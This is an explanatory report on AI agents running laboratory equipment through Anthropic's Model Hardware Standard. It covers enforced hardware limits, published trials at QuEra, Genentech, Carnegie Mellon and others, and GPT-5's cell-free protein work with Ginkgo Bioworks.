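QuEra, a quantum computing company, tested MHS on its lasers. Its *Holding the Light* (2026) explains that MHS enforces bounds, interlocks and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model. A bound is a range that a setting must stay within. An interlock blocks an action until a condition is met, such as a door being closed. An emergency stop halts the machine. At Carnegie Mellon, researchers staged six faults and the system blocked them all before any device moved, though noze rightly calls that a small sample.

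It isn't clear who can change the limits. Strands Agents writes that agents operate within them "by default", which suggests that somebody can override them. In late August, noze found that Anthropic had not published a security model or tests for checking that a driver follows the standard. Without such tests, enforcement of the limits may depend on how carefully each developer wrote their driver.

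New EU machinery rules that apply from 20 January 2027 cover AI-based safety functions. TNW suggests that an MHS file limiting an arm's speed could count as a regulated safety component, but this is far from certain because a fixed speed cap doesn't need any AI.

Even a perfect set of limits would prevent only dangerous or impossible actions, not experimental errors. For example, a robot could safely move 100 microlitres of water into the wrong well.

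### Three ways to send commands

An agent can reach MHS drivers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the command line or code files. MCP is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to software and data. It gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. Alek Kemeny of Anthropic's technical staff compared it to USB in an interview for *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026).

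On the command line, the model types instructions into a text window, as a programmer would. With code files, it writes a program that calls the drivers. None of these routes requires Claude, and MHS also works with other companies' models.

An MCP request usually performs one action and returns one result, so the model can decide what to do next after each action. A code file can contain thousands of commands for several devices, and all of them can run before the model makes another decision.

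### Live reasoning and fixed scripts

An agent that reasons at every step takes a measurement, thinks about it, sends a command and checks the result. This suits unfamiliar equipment because the agent can adjust as soon as a reading looks wrong, but the process is slow. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), Phillip Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, attributes the delay to the models' thinking time and the speed of internet connections. He adds that live control by a language model may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but he expects both problems to be solvable.

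An AI agent can operate equipment by reasoning at each step or by writing a script for the machines to follow. In Anthropic's laser-alignment example, Claude did both. It first adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam had moved, and repeated the process to work out what its adjustments did. It then used what it had learned to write a deterministic script, a program that responds in the same way whenever it receives the same inputs. After that, a single command could align the laser without Claude reasoning at each step.

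Some equipment runs too fast for a model to control by reasoning in real time. QuEra's lasers depend on a feedback loop that works in microseconds, faster than any language model can produce a word. Even the recovery script that Claude wrote for QuEra only supervises that loop from outside.

Pipetting is slow enough to allow a few seconds of thought, but live control makes an experiment harder to repeat exactly. A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, and its pauses vary in length. If Claude has to stop an enzyme reaction in eight wells and thinks for two seconds before some wells and 20 before others, the results will differ partly because some reactions ran longer. A script can keep the intervals equal, and another laboratory with the same equipment can run the same file.

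A script covers only the situations its author anticipated. QuEra's engineers had this problem with a recovery script they wrote by hand. Claude's replacement for it reads the instruments and chooses between branches based on what it finds, so the laser's movements can vary from run to run, but the rules for choosing them stay fixed.

noze sees one pattern in all the early MHS projects, in which the agent produces a script and then leaves. That goes too far. QuEra still keeps Claude in the loop when it tunes its lasers, as opposed to recovering them after a fault. At the University of Washington, an agent watches DNA-copying reactions as they run and halts them at the right moment.

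Because both methods are in use, "Claude runs the experiment" could mean that Claude chooses every command during the run, that it wrote a program beforehand that now runs without it, or that it only starts a procedure people have already set up. The last is close to the work at Janelia as described by Bast, who said that once everything is connected, "running an experiment looks like asking Claude to start it".

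According to TNW, Anthropic said that in a demonstration, a scientist at the drug company Genentech sent Claude a PDF of an experiment, which Claude then carried out autonomously. The scientist had designed the experiment, so Claude's part began with turning the design into commands.

It is easy to confuse an AI model operating equipment with a program the model wrote operating it. In a press release, QuEra (2026) describes the finished recovery software as an ordinary program, "not a model making decisions at runtime", but also credits "the AI agent" with recovering the laser from every real fault during the pilot. Claude may have handled some of those faults itself while developing the script, but the script probably handled others.

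When Claude writes a script, its role in the seven tasks shifts from controlling the bench work to writing the protocol. Running the script is very similar to the scripted automation that laboratories have used for decades, except that a model wrote the script.

How people can oversee the work depends on whether the model writes a script beforehand or sends commands during the run. A scientist can read a whole script before anything moves, or try it on a simulated machine first. With Strands Robots, switching from a simulated arm to a real one means changing a single setting. Nobody can read a live agent's commands in advance, because the agent has not chosen them yet. A person can approve each command, but then has to stay with the machine for the entire run.

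### A dilution, step by step

A serial dilution is a routine way to make a row of samples, each weaker than the one before. The following hypothetical example uses only food dye and water. The commands are also hypothetical because Anthropic hasn't published the real format.

A scientist asks Claude to measure how the colour reading falls as the dye gets weaker. Well 1 of a plastic plate holds 200 microlitres (µL) of dye at a concentration of 100 micromolar. Wells 2 to 8 each hold 100 µL of water. The liquid handler moves 100 µL from well 1 to well 2 and mixes. Well 2 now contains equal parts dye solution and water, so its concentration is half as high, 50 micromolar. The machine then moves 100 µL from well 2 to well 3, and continues along the row. After *n* steps, the newest well has a concentration, in micromolar, of

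100 / 2ⁿ

Step 3 gives 100/8, or 12.5. Step 7, which fills well 8, gives 100/128, or about 0.78.

| Stage | Command | Reading returned | What could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the equipment | Liquid handler: read plate position. Plate reader: read status | Plate present; reader idle | The plate is missing or the reader is busy |
| Approve the plan | None | None | The scientist says no |
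| Dilute, for *n* = 1 to 7 | Liquid handler: write "move 100 µL from well *n* to well *n* + 1, then mix" | Transfer complete | The driver rejects any volume larger than the tip can hold |
| Even out the volumes | Liquid handler: write "discard 100 µL from well 8" | Transfer complete | The waste container is full |
| Carry the plate | Robotic arm: write "move plate to reader" at a set speed | Plate at reader | The speed exceeds the arm's limit, or an interlock finds the reader's tray closed |
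| Measure the colour | Plate reader: write the wavelength of light, then read all eight wells | 1.60, 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 | The scientist or Claude finds the readings implausible |

A person in the room could also press the emergency stop at any point while the machines were moving.

Under live control, Claude would send each command and read each reply. If a transfer takes four commands (pick up a tip, draw up the liquid, dispense and mix, drop the tip), a plate with seven transfers takes 28. Five seconds of thought before each command would add 140 seconds per plate, or almost four hours over 100 plates. A script could run the same commands in a short loop, and Claude would only need to look at the final readings.

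If the tip sucks in some air in step 2 and moves only 50 µL, well 3 ends up at about 16.7 micromolar instead of 25. The error carries down the row, leaving wells 4 to 8 at two-thirds of their intended concentrations too. No command broke a limit, so the liquid handler will report a completed transfer unless it has a sensor that detects air. With a sensor, a live agent could stop immediately, and so could a script if its author had included the check.

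Without one, the first sign of trouble appears in the plate reader's results, where well 4 reads about 0.13 instead of 0.20. Claude might notice that the readings stop halving properly after well 2 and suspect a bad transfer. It could then report the problem and wait, or, in a closed loop, start a fresh plate without asking anyone.

### What PyLabRobot and SiLA 2 already did

Much of this was possible before MHS. PyLabRobot is a free, open-source Python library that its developers describe as a single interface for any liquid handler, plate reader, pump, scale or heater shaker it supports, on Windows, macOS or Linux. Users can send simple commands one at a time and test changes to a protocol in seconds instead of minutes. Language models are good at writing Python, so an agent could already use PyLabRobot to do the pipetting and measurements in the dilution if the library supported the machines.

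SiLA 2, a standard for communication with laboratory instruments, has existed since 2018. It includes machine-readable definitions of instruments' features, and programmers can use it from several languages, including Python and C++. Its developers were still updating it when noze checked in August 2026.

According to noze, MHS adds a device description for language models that includes physical constraints and safety limits. This is useful but only a modest advantage, because a good model can also read PyLabRobot's documentation or a SiLA 2 definition. Tags should help most with equipment that lacks proper documentation, such as a microscope that a laboratory built itself. The enforced limits are probably the more important addition for an agent, because a warning in the documentation can't block a bad command.

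MHS still needs a driver for each device, and the device needs a programming interface. Kemeny told Forlini that some existing equipment lacks one, and Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one. Even so, the Carnegie Mellon team managed to include its menu-only plate reader, presumably with a driver that operated the on-screen controls.

Wide use of MHS will depend on equipment manufacturers. Tecan, which makes liquid handlers, is adding MHS support to its Fluent machines, and Universal Robots plans to do the same for its robotics platform. Jonah Cool, who leads Anthropic's science partnerships, told Forlini that the company wants to keep scientists from being locked in to one vendor.

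### Who can use it now

In August, Anthropic gave a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers access to MHS and invited others to join a waiting list. It intends to make the standard open source, but said it had more work to do first and gave no date. On 29 August, noze found no official public copy of the specification, only other people's projects inspired by the announcement. Anthropic appears not to have made a general release by early December 2026.

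Anthropic hasn't said that its own biology laboratory uses MHS either, so Deutscher's suggestion that it would is still a guess. The August announcement describes work at Genentech, Janelia and other outside organisations, and doesn't give a location for the laser that Claude aligned. In a promotional video that Buntz quotes, Kemeny said that Anthropic had spent the past year "putting AI to work inside labs and manufacturing facilities". Anthropic formed its life sciences research group only in the spring of 2026, so at least the early part of that work must have happened elsewhere. If Anthropic had connected any of its own instruments through MHS by September, Claude was not yet running them, according to Amodei.

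## What trials of AI-operated equipment have shown

Before Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard, a handful of outside laboratories and companies used it to let Claude work with real equipment, and six of them described their projects in some detail. Anthropic has also tested Claude on a robot dog, and outside researchers have tested language models on pipetting robots, lasers and robotic arms.

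In trials, Claude has done best at connecting devices, which it does quickly even with hardware it has not used before. It can also run known procedures, although few runs have been published. It is much less dependable at noticing and fixing physical problems, unless the instruments report them as numbers.

### Connecting devices

Zihao Song, a PhD student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including the time spent writing their drivers. Song had spent weeks on earlier attempts at automation before abandoning them, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a critical essay on the trials. At Carnegie Mellon, noze reports, the drivers and the software to coordinate the team's incompatible machines took about eight hours, compared with the several weeks a vendor usually needs.

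At Janelia, Virginie Ruetten images zebrafish to study how sleep helps the body recover from stress. Her microscope is the one that had needed seven vendors' programs. The gain she reports from MHS is a shorter set-up time, so the project provides little evidence of how well Claude would run an imaging experiment.

All of these comparisons set one successful project against an estimate or a memory of how long such work takes. Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, described in *Project Fetch* (2025), improved on this by including a control group. The company randomly divided eight of its staff, none with much experience of robots, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own program, and finally without anyone steering. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and the other had only the internet.

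The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect information they found online and discarded the easiest way to connect, until the organisers gave them a hint. Without that hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been wider. But the team without Claude was faster at some later tasks, such as writing a program to steer the robot. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of which was a distraction.

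In June 2026, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, reported a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without a team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved Claude's commands and approved each move to the next task. The trial left out the tasks that needed a handheld controller. On the four remaining tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

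| Who did the work | Total time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Ten months earlier, Opus 4.1, working alone, had failed even to connect to the robot. The comparison is with beginners, and an experienced roboticist would have been much faster than either team. But scientists who want to automate a bench are often beginners at robotics too, so this is good evidence that Claude can save them a lot of time.

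Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to get it there. People using the controller had succeeded by watching the ball drift off course and correcting each nudge. Neither human team had managed to program the robot to fetch the ball, although a researcher with more robotics experience later did.

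Much bench work doesn't need that skill. A liquid handler comes programmed to move a tip to a well, so Claude only has to specify which well. The skill would matter if a robotic arm had to pick up a tube that had fallen over.

### Running a known procedure

The Carnegie Mellon team had Claude run a dose-response experiment, which measures a substance's effect at a series of concentrations. The machines made and measured a serial dilution of a coloured dye, which stood in for a drug. In the first run, the top concentration of 200 micrograms per millilitre was too high, and the readings levelled off. The fitted curve had an R² below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match to the data. Claude rejected the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result.

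The team reports that no person intervened at any point, which makes the trial a closed loop, although a small one with a single cycle. The team had designed the workflow so that the agent could judge the curve and change the range, and an expert would probably have made the same choice. People had chosen the experiment, the dye and the method of analysis.

Anthropic says that these experiments ran about three times faster than under the group's earlier practice. It isn't clear whether this saved machine time, scientists' time, or both. The difference matters to a laboratory deciding whether to copy the set-up, because a run that takes just as long but needs nobody present could be more useful than a quicker one that somebody has to watch.

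At the University of Washington, Song's agent supervises quantitative PCR (qPCR), which copies a stretch of DNA by repeated heating and cooling while an instrument tracks the amount. Anthropic writes that the agent halts the reaction, but *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* describes it as less independent. In that account, the agent recognises the pattern in the growth curve and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, it ends the reaction and cools the samples to 4 °C. The researcher still oversees the run by making this decision, but is spared the tedious watching that comes before it.

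Tetsuwan also ran qPCR on samples for a citizen-science project about pollution in San Pedro Creek, California. Anthropic claims only that MHS "helped orchestrate" the workflow. Showing that the machines can work together is useful, but it doesn't establish how accurate the pollution measurements were.

Genentech's project was a proof of concept for the BCA assay, a standard test for the total amount of protein in a sample. The assay needs a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Claude had to find the pipetting speeds for water and a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin that would best match an expert's transfers on the same plate. It chose about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts considered both reasonable. According to noze, the match was much worse for the protein solution, with an error of 0.181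 compared with 0.016 for water. These figures measure only the pipetting, not the success rate of the full assay.

The best outside evidence on known procedures comes from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The researchers asked models to write a script that would make a pipetting robot join pieces of DNA by a widely used method called Gibson assembly. Software checked whether each script ran, used the right reagents and volumes, and kept the mixture at the right temperature for the right time. For comparison, the researchers paid biologists who could program in Python to do the same task in up to five hours without AI.

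Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten of their runs. The nine human experts averaged 20%, even after the researchers corrected their simple typing errors. Some of the experts' mistakes were in the biology and others in the programming, so the low average partly reflects how few people are good at both.

The team then tried the task on a real robot, using an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and told it which wells held which liquids. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. Whenever the script failed to load, the assistant pasted in the error message, and the model fixed the problem in one try. The assistant made no other changes.

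All three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing. This was a better test than most of the partner trials because it produced a molecule that others could check. But the conditions were favourable, since the method is well documented, the deck was already set up, and the model never had to deal with a physical fault once the robot started moving.

### Noticing and repairing physical faults

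A correct script can still fail because of a missing tip or, as in the dilution example, an air bubble. Even a very capable AI model can't respond to such a failure if it doesn't show up in the model's data. Some expensive machines have pressure sensors that detect these failures. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for pipetting robots, notes that the Opentrons OT-2, a cheaper robot common in academic laboratories, does not monitor whether it has drawn up or released any liquid.

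At Genentech, the data contained signs of a physical problem, but Claude misread them. Protein solutions foam easily, and bubbles change the volume that a pipette tip draws up, interfere with the sensor that finds the liquid's surface, and spoil the final light measurement. When Claude received an error caused by bubbles, it retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the fault was physical, not a software bug, and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less.

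Claude followed that advice for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as reusable instructions. Claude had also recovered by itself from failed tip pickups and liquid-detection errors. Trying again often fixes those faults, as it does with software errors, but it makes foam worse. Anyone who has shaken a protein sample would know that, but the machine's message doesn't explain it.

The Carnegie Mellon team staged six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked the run each time, which supports the narrower claim that MHS can refuse to start under bad conditions. Each fault was detectable before the run, whereas foam appears during one, and someone else still has to make the repair when the system refuses to start.

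Misplaced equipment is a sensible fault to test because people load most machines by hand. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) points out that a plate in the wrong slot can cause a collision, damage the robot or send liquid to the wrong place. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, attributes roughly 80% of the errors involving its robotic arms to badly placed labware.

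In another Automata demonstration, a robotic arm reached for a rack of tubes that wasn't there, and the control software called Claude through MHS. Cameras confirmed that the rack was missing, and the system found it in a centrifuge. Claude then sent back a plan to pick up the rack, put it on the scanner and repeat the scan. The software carried out the plan, checked the camera again and continued. Of the partners' examples, this is the clearest case of Claude dealing with a physical fault without help. However, it is a single example from a company promoting its product, with no figure for how often the procedure fails.

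Tetsuwan's system spotted bubbles in a reagent through a camera and worked out that a centrifuge would remove them. Anthropic says the agent then found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* relays Tetsuwan's own account, in which the system sealed the plate and messaged an operator to carry it to the centrifuge and later back. Both versions can be true. The agent did well to notice the bubbles and choose a remedy, but a person did much of the physical work in this "autonomous" recovery.

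Some faults never trigger an error. Tetsuwan also ran a closed-loop study of pipetting precision, with 9,143 dispenses. The company found that about a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates. The effect is well known, but its size surprised the team. Every machine had worked properly, and an agent that trusted the readings would have attributed this variation to pipetting.

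### QuEra's laser recovery

The most thorough trial was outside biology and involved the lasers that QuEra's quantum computers use to control atoms. Each laser has to hold its frequency to about one part in a trillion. A knock or a change in temperature can push a laser into a neighbouring state, where it seems stable but has the wrong frequency. To recover it, an expert sweeps a coarse control until the laser jumps back, makes finer adjustments, and checks the result against a wavelength reference. This takes five to ten minutes, and the expert sometimes has to drive to the laboratory at night to do it.

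QuEra gave Claude control of a test set-up worth about $0.7 million. According to noze, four instances of Claude divided the work. One suggested an improvement to the recovery script, another wrote it, a third ran it on the laser, and a fourth read the log and decided what to change. They completed hundreds of cycles overnight with nobody present.

In the final test, the script recovered the laser in 695 of 700 trials, or 99.3%. QuEra reports the same figure in its blog post, with 100 timed trials for each of seven kinds of disturbance. The script received no information about which disturbance had occurred. Recovery took between 0.9 and 14 seconds. QuEra traced all five failures to one condition of the test equipment, and the script correctly reported each one. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times without anyone disturbing it, and recovered automatically every time.

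The figure for the old method is less certain. noze and *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* both report that an earlier, hand-written script worked only 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds. The 58% figure isn't in QuEra's blog post or press release, and seems to come from the account Anthropic published alongside its announcement. That account and QuEra's also differ on how long four specialists had spent on the old script, with one giving several months and the other two to three weeks. It is also unclear whether the old script faced the same mix of disturbances. The improvement over an expert's five to ten minutes doesn't depend on the old script's results.

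Although the work was described as "unattended", QuEra says that engineers set the scope, reviewed every step and decided what counted as proof. They can't have reviewed hundreds of overnight cycles as they happened, so they must have done much of the reviewing afterwards. Evgeny Ostroumov, the laser specialist on the project, more than once stopped Claude from pursuing ideas that looked right but were wrong. Claude also often stopped to ask permission for anything slightly risky, and some experiments sat paused all night because nobody was there to answer.

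The script runs without Claude, so the 99.3% measures a program that Claude wrote. In a second experiment, Claude itself adjusted 12 settings that determine how steadily the laser holds its frequency, measuring the noise after each of about 12,500 changes. Before this tuning, the laser dropped out 1.6 times an hour when left alone. Afterwards it ran for about 19 hours without dropping out, compared with about 30 dropouts expected at the earlier rate. In measurements with an independent instrument, Claude's settings and a specialist's performed equally well across most of the range, but Claude's also suppressed a source of noise that the specialist had missed.

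These impressive results show that Claude can repair a fault when it has good measurements and many chances to try. A laser provides both, because its readings arrive at once, a failed attempt takes a few seconds, and nothing is used up. But a foaming protein sample may give one misleading reading and then be spoiled. noze also reports that, even with the laser, Claude couldn't diagnose problems in the hardware itself, because it understood the equipment through its software.

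### Tests without a partner's help

An experimental physicist ran a much simpler laser trial without MHS, described in *I Gave Claude a Laser*. Claude Opus 4.5 controlled a power supply connected to a cheap laser diode and could read the light output from a meter. It came within 1.3% of a 5-milliwatt target output in all three runs, but did well in only one run of three when asked to find the current at which the diode starts to produce laser light.

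The difference came mostly from an early choice of voltage. In one failed run, Claude set the voltage too low, so raising the current had no effect. It kept raising the current until it ran out of permitted steps, without checking why 140 milliamps gave the same light as 10. As in the foam error, Claude had a reading that pointed to a possible problem with the equipment but continued as if the equipment were fine.

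The physicist also asked Claude to estimate the threshold without switching the laser on fully. Claude wrote sensible plans and then broke them, often on the first step. Warnings about eye safety made no difference. By the author's count, only one of 13 runs genuinely succeeded, and its prompt supplied the right voltage, the likely range of the threshold and an exact light level at which to stop. Several stronger Claude models have come out since, so the failure rate is probably out of date.

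Newer models still have trouble when they control robots directly. *EmbodiedLab*, an October 2026 benchmark in which agents have to carry out measurements, found an average success rate of 19.3% on tasks that asked for a quantity. Accepting answers with ten times the permitted error raised this only to 20.7%, so few of the failures were near misses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only 20% of the time even when it was given the method and the formulas, so planning wasn't always the obstacle.

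*Labference* (2026) distinguishes choosing the right object from physically handling it in a laboratory weighing task. A GPT-driven controller selected the right object but failed to carry out the physical task. Robot-control models trained to turn images and instructions into movements moved objects successfully but picked the wrong ones. *ROSWORLD* (2026) found a similar gap outside the laboratory. Five models completed 185 of 200 computer tasks in the ordinary way, but only 49 when they had to act through a robotic arm with a probe, and 47 with a pair of robotic hands.

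Agents can recover from failed actions, but slowly. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) tracked current agents across 12 robotics benchmarks. They recovered from 37.7% of failed actions within ten further actions, and from 63.7% by the end of the task. They succeeded in 85.7% of attempts with no failed actions and 48.5% of those with three or more. Harder tasks produce more failed actions, so the failures don't explain the whole difference.

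All of this is harder than the problem in most of the MHS trials, where the instruments could already make the necessary movements. This suggests that a laboratory will get better results from Claude by giving it calibrated machines and clear commands than by asking it to steer an arm towards a tube.

### How much the numbers can support

Small trials leave room for high failure rates. If a system fails each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* attempts without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

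*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The table applies this to the trials that reported counts. QuEra's 700 trials included five failures, so the calculation for them is slightly different, but the standard is the same.

| Trial | Result | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| DNA assembly by robot (Liu and colleagues) | 3 of 3 | 63% |
| Staged faults at Carnegie Mellon | 6 of 6 | 39% |
| Unprovoked laser faults at QuEra | 43 of 43 | 7% |
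| Staged laser faults at QuEra | 695 of 700 | 1.5% |

Even this is generous for Carnegie Mellon, because it treats six faults that the team chose as a random sample of everything that could go wrong. The true rates are probably well below these limits, but three successful assemblies don't guarantee that the hundredth would work.

Forlini reported that only a handful of companies had access to the preview, and Anthropic published their accounts in a product announcement. A laboratory that tried MHS and gave up would have been unlikely to appear there. The partners were fairly frank about problems, and the foam error is public only because Genentech and Anthropic described it. That frankness makes their accounts more credible, but it can't replace a count of all the runs, including the abandoned ones.

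Some of the published numbers also need correcting. Tetsuwan tested whether its model predicted pipetting precision better than the manufacturer's specification. In Anthropic's account, the model did better in 31 of 45 comparisons, and the probability of doing as well by chance was about 0.001. Tetsuwan's own account gives 33 wins and a probability of about 0.003. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* calculates that 31 wins would give a probability of 0.016 on the usual two-sided test, so at least one figure in Anthropic's account is wrong. Both accounts report that the model's predictions were about 12% better.

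It is also hard to tell how much of the success is due to Claude. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, argues that reliable schedulers, calibrated instruments and task-specific error handling provide much of the autonomy in automated laboratories. Carnegie Mellon's threefold gain could have come largely from connecting its machines. A fair test would run the same experiment through the same drivers twice, once with Claude in charge and once with a script written by a competent engineer, and count how often someone had to fix something.

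## How far other AI-directed laboratories have gone

The trials of Anthropic's hardware standard were mostly small. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI began a much larger experiment with Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six months, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed tens of thousands of chemical mixtures, and robots in Ginkgo's Boston laboratory tested them. The companies' paper describes human intervention as "largely limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. The wording in the Reuters story is similar, and the paper gives enough detail to show how much human work such a phrase can cover.

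### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

Biologists usually make proteins inside living cells. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break the cells open and mix the contents, called lysate, with salts, amino acids, energy sources and DNA for the protein they want. The method is fast, but the ingredients affect one another, so finding a cheap mixture takes a lot of trial and error. The companies wanted to lower the cost per gram of one test protein, which glows green so that a plate reader can measure how much each mixture makes.

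Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that GPT-5 designed 384-well plates in each round. Each plate tested 78 mixtures in four wells apiece, and the remaining wells held controls and reference samples. A validation program then checked that each design had the right layout and enough repeats, and that it used only reagents and volumes the laboratory could supply. Some designs failed, so GPT-5 produced twice as many as the team needed.

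Software turned each valid design into a run on Ginkgo's equipment. Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. The machines dispensed the ingredients, kept most plates at 30 °C for 20 hours, and measured the glow. Software then calculated the amount of protein and sent the results back to GPT-5, which wrote notebook entries about them and designed the next plates. GPT-5's part took about an hour per cycle, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

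GPT-5 designed the experiments, interpreted the results and chose what to test next, but it didn't control the robots. Scripted automation did most of the bench work, and Ginkgo's staff wrote all the scripts because they wanted the model to explore mixtures instead of debugging robot code. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, calls the laboratory the "Waymo" of biology, after the driverless taxi company.

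People also changed the experiment as it went along:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed before or during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated reagents that the machines dispensed unreliably |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Began adding reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and lysate; gave GPT-5 the internet, a computer, more data and the paper describing the best existing method |
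| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Scored GPT-5's reasoning against a checklist to select designs |

These rounds add up to 480 plates and 28,008 mixtures, although the paper gives a total of 29,527 mixtures. For the whole project, it reports over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses those figures.

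### Where the saving came from

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the best published method, which cost $698 a gram. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set the earlier record, told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

It is harder to say how much of the saving was GPT-5's doing. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the grams of protein it makes:

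Earlier method: $1,676 / 2.4 g ≈ $698 per gram

New mixture: $1,283 / 3.04 g ≈ $422 per gram

A litre of reaction mixture became about 23% cheaper and made 27% more protein. By the paper's figures, roughly five-sixths of the saving per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. People probably chose to use less, because the methods section gives fixed amounts of both for all reactions unless otherwise noted. GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that made more protein with less of these expensive ingredients, but people had improved the quality of both by then.

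Performance jumped in round 4, after people had changed the ingredients, the data and GPT-5's tools all at once. Before receiving the paper on the earlier method, GPT-5 did suggest several of the ingredients that made that method cheap. But Smith and colleagues report no comparison with an ordinary statistical optimiser, and other groups had already used machine learning on cell-free synthesis, so a simpler program might have found some of the same savings.

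A newer language model might also have found more. Reshma Shetty, another of Ginkgo's founders, said in a radio report carried by WNMU-FM (2026) that the team used "off-the-shelf GPT-5". That model is now more than a year old.

The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that people carried out by hand in small tubes. On the robots' 384-well plates, where the liquid gets less oxygen, the same mixture made only 0.29 grams per litre, barely more than the estimated 0.25 for the earlier method. Another of GPT-5's mixtures made 0.72 grams per litre on the plates, though results varied widely between repeats. It cost nearly the same in tubes, at $430 a gram, so it is probably more useful for a robotic laboratory.

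The team also tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins. It made six of them in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory test, so the recipe is useful beyond the green protein but may need adjusting for each new one.

### What "largely limited" left for people to do

The paper's list of contributions includes eight people who loaded and unloaded materials and did the manual experiments, six who monitored the laboratory remotely, eight who prepared lysate, and five who prepared reagent solutions. Some people did more than one job, and the paper doesn't include the hours spent on any of this work.

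Some of the work people did needed considerable skill. In its round 1 notebook entries, GPT-5 criticised the variation between wells that should have given the same result, which exceeded 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff had to work out what was wrong with the liquids and fix it. They tested the reagents by hand, diluted some that the machines dispensed inaccurately, and changed others to stop solids from forming. The typical variation fell to 17%.

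OpenAI acknowledges that the project required "human oversight" for improving protocols and handling reagents. Here that means practical work by experienced operators rather than approving a plan or watching for danger. Shetty and Kelly also stressed that people have to supply the right questions and constraints, according to NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (June 2026).

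GPT-5 made few serious mistakes that reached the robots. After the plates had run, the team found fundamental flaws in only two of the 480. In one, GPT-5 included so many reagents that the total volume exceeded the limit. This is apparently the plate for which, according to Scientific American, GPT-5 specified a negative amount of water. Technicians noticed the error and ran the plate anyway with slightly more liquid, and the team then tightened the validation program.

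In the other, GPT-5 converted nanolitres to microlitres by dividing by a million instead of a thousand. Every test well ended up with only the sugars glucose and ribose, and made no protein. Two bad plates in 480 is an impressive record, but all the designs had already passed the validation program, and GPT-5's error rate would have been higher without it.

The project comes close to Level 3 on Beal and Rogers's scale. It is strong evidence that a language model can direct months of useful biology experiments. The "limited" human intervention included writing every robot script, making the key ingredients and fixing the chemistry between rounds.

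### Laboratories that divide the work differently

Ginkgo opened its laboratory to outside customers on 2 March 2026, from $39 a run. It will also build a 97-robot laboratory at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre in Washington State. The new laboratory should be operating by 2030.

PNNL already has an agent, AutoLabs, that writes instructions for a laboratory robot, the one job Ginkgo's staff did not give to GPT-5. A scientist gives AutoLabs an experimental goal, and it writes the instructions for the robot to mix, heat, stir and filter samples. PNNL (2026) says that automating these steps lets researchers do five to ten times as many experiments as they could by hand. Much of that gain must come from the robot, which could also run instructions written by a person, while the agent saves people from having to write them.

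*Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that AutoLabs checks its own instructions for errors but still needs an expert in the loop. The system has so far worked with a single automated workstation, and its developers plan to extend it to other equipment. It matches Level 2 fairly well.

The academic chemistry agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* chooses and interprets measurements within limits set by a researcher. Organic chemists confirmed the agent's readings of the data and its judgements about which samples had failed. Their confirmation is better evidence than the agent's own report of success, although the task, ranking oxidants, is a modest one for an expert.

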